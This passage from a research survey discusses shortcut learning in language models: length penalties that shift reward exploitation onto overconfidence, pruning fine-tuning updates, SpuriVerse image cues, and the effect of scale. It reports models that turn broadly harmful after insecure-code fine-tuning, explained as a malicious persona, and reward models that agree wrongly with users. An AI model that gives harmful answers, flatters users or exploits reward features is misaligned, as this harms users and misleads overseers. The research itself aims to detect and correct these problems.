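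Reward should not depend on length when quality is held fixed. This standard is more useful than requiring zero correlation between length and reward, because a competent judge would also give higher scores to many longer answers. A similar objection applies to treating "amazing" as an artifact in film reviews. The standard is easy to apply in mathematics, where an answer can grow from 171 to 477 words and stay correct. It is much harder to apply to advice or an essay, where nobody can hold quality fixed as precisely.

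### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a simple penalty on answer length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for 600 steps with a learned reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
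|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

With the length penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so RLHF alone did not cause the decline.

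Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Training can no longer raise the reward by making answers longer, so it exploits a related feature instead. Scimeca and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, which relied on size when colour was unavailable. Confidence is a plausible replacement for length, since hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to score it lower. But the experiment does not prove that confidence caused the drop in accuracy. A model trained to be brief may also leave out facts or working that would have helped it answer correctly. Penalising confidence as well as length would help separate these explanations.

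Length may be linked to other biases too. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery, although how often the model gave in to users did not change significantly in the training experiment.

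Standard tests of reward models can miss such side effects because they use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof uses four starting language models with the same reward model, correction and test answers. Every score on the test answers is identical across the four cases, but the outcomes after training range from a clean improvement to a decline. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

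They recommend using the corrected reward to train a language model or to select among many answers, and then measuring other biases as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to confirm success. When they retested one length correction, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts combined, but four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt.

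### Removing the smallest parts of a fine-tuning update

Language models can also pick up shortcuts when developers fine-tune them on labelled examples. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reduced such shortcuts by editing the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For each weight matrix, that change can be written as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

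Each component responds to one input pattern, *v*, and produces one output pattern, *u*. Its singular value, σ, is its size, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest. Sun and Troitskii kept the largest ones and deleted the rest, without further training.

They tested three models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on toxic comments, MNLI, FEVER and a set of question pairs that may be paraphrases. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, deleting small components narrowed the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the components. It mattered which components remained, since keeping the smallest ones instead made accuracy collapse and keeping random ones gave results in between.

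Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores broad task patterns in the large components of its update and less consistent cues in the small ones. A simpler possibility is that deleting most of the update moves the model partway back to its state before it learned the shortcut. They acknowledge that both explanations may be partly right. In one test, they added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. The original model could already classify reviews, so the marker was the main thing left to learn. Deleting components then raised accuracy from about 51% to 87% by undoing the fine-tuning.

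The method can edit a model without group labels, but the reported results use the number of components that worked best for each combination. Finding that number requires group labels, so the benefit might be smaller without them.

### Emergent misalignment as a learned correlation

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect as shortcut learning. On this account, the training examples combine the task of writing insecure code with a hidden factor, the persona of someone who wants to cause harm, and the model learns both.

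They describe a model's response *y* to a prompt *x* as a mixture over personas *p*:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 20% on every prompt, and this persona gives harmful answers half the time. Harmful answers then rise from 0.05% to 10% of all answers, even on topics that never appeared in training.

The main evidence for this account is a comparison by Betley and colleagues. When they presented the same insecure code as educational material, the broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the implied intention behind it seems to matter.

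Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a correction. They fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which learns a small added update while leaving the original weights fixed, and took the largest component of the update to each matrix as the hidden factor. They then retrained the original model while blocking changes to the weights in that direction. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to zero when they excluded incoherent responses, and from 59.1% to zero when they included them. The model was being trained to write vulnerable code, and the share of its code completions with vulnerabilities fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%.

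The method also worked on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, though less completely. In a model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The researchers trained the other model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly by right-leaning writers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, but with the method it rose only to 39.7%.

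These results support the idea that one component accounts for much of the unwanted change, but do not prove that it represents a persona. The theory assumes that the hidden factor pushes the weights in a consistent direction and much harder than the task does, and the researchers chose datasets where this was plausible. Unlike the spurious cues in a classifier, the hidden factor cannot help tell training examples apart, because every example in the insecure-code data shares the same persona. The persona is unusual only compared with the text the model saw before fine-tuning.

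In the two fine-tuning studies, Sun and Troitskii remove the smallest components, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues block the largest. These approaches do not necessarily conflict, because a persona present in every example pushes the weights the same way each time, while a cue such as word overlap has many exceptions. The kind of fine-tuning also differs. Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights directly and did not find the same benefit in LoRA models. A component's size alone therefore does not identify it as a shortcut, and deleting the small components could leave a malicious persona in place.

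### Umbrellas on sunny days

Models that answer questions about images can rely on correlations even without fine-tuning. If an image shows someone with an umbrella in bright sunshine, a model may answer that it is raining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such correlations in a test called SpuriVerse.

The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a spurious cue might explain. For each error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. A question stayed in the test only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

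The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. None scored above 37.9% on the original 124 questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64% to 85%. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They built the test from GPT-4o's mistakes, so its score of 15.3% is unsurprising, and other models may find the same questions hard. The generated images are a fairer test, and the best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%.

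Fine-tuning on generated images with misleading cues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original SpuriVerse questions about correlations it had not trained on. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that some of models' normal performance depends on shortcuts. The model may also have learned a new shortcut, rejecting whatever the most prominent object suggests, because the obvious answer was always wrong in the training images. This would help on SpuriVerse and hurt on ordinary photographs. Adding ordinary questions to the training data made this drop smaller, and the model then scored 74.5% on ordinary questions and 64.8% on SpuriVerse.

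### Do scale and pretraining help?

Larger models relied less on shortcuts in some of these experiments, but size did not reliably prevent the problem. When the correct answer was always option A, the larger Qwen2.5 models did well, while Llama 3.1-8B failed badly. A model that already solves most problems may learn less from GRPO, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all of the model's answers to a question earn the same reward. That would make the larger models resistant to this kind of training without making them better at recognising a shortcut.

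One 8-billion-parameter reward model that Fein and colleagues tested wrongly agreed with users in 23.7% of cases, compared with 43.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same training pipeline. But another 8-billion-parameter model, from a different developer, did so in 58.3% of cases. In Liu and colleagues' *DynaCF* experiments, the larger reward model scored 49.8% on the hard pairs with ordinary training, which is no better than chance, and the smaller one scored 41.3%.

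SpuriVerse shows more clearly that scale can fail to help. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher than the 11-billion-parameter version on ordinary questions (78.2% vs. 73.1%) but lower on the original misleading ones (31.5% vs. 37.9%). The training experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show how the largest current models would respond to the same confounded data.

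None of these studies varied pretraining on its own. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer cues but still used most of those tested. Pretraining can also create shortcuts. The SpuriVerse models probably learned associations such as umbrellas with rain from the same broad data that made them good at ordinary questions, since nobody fine-tuned them to make these associations.
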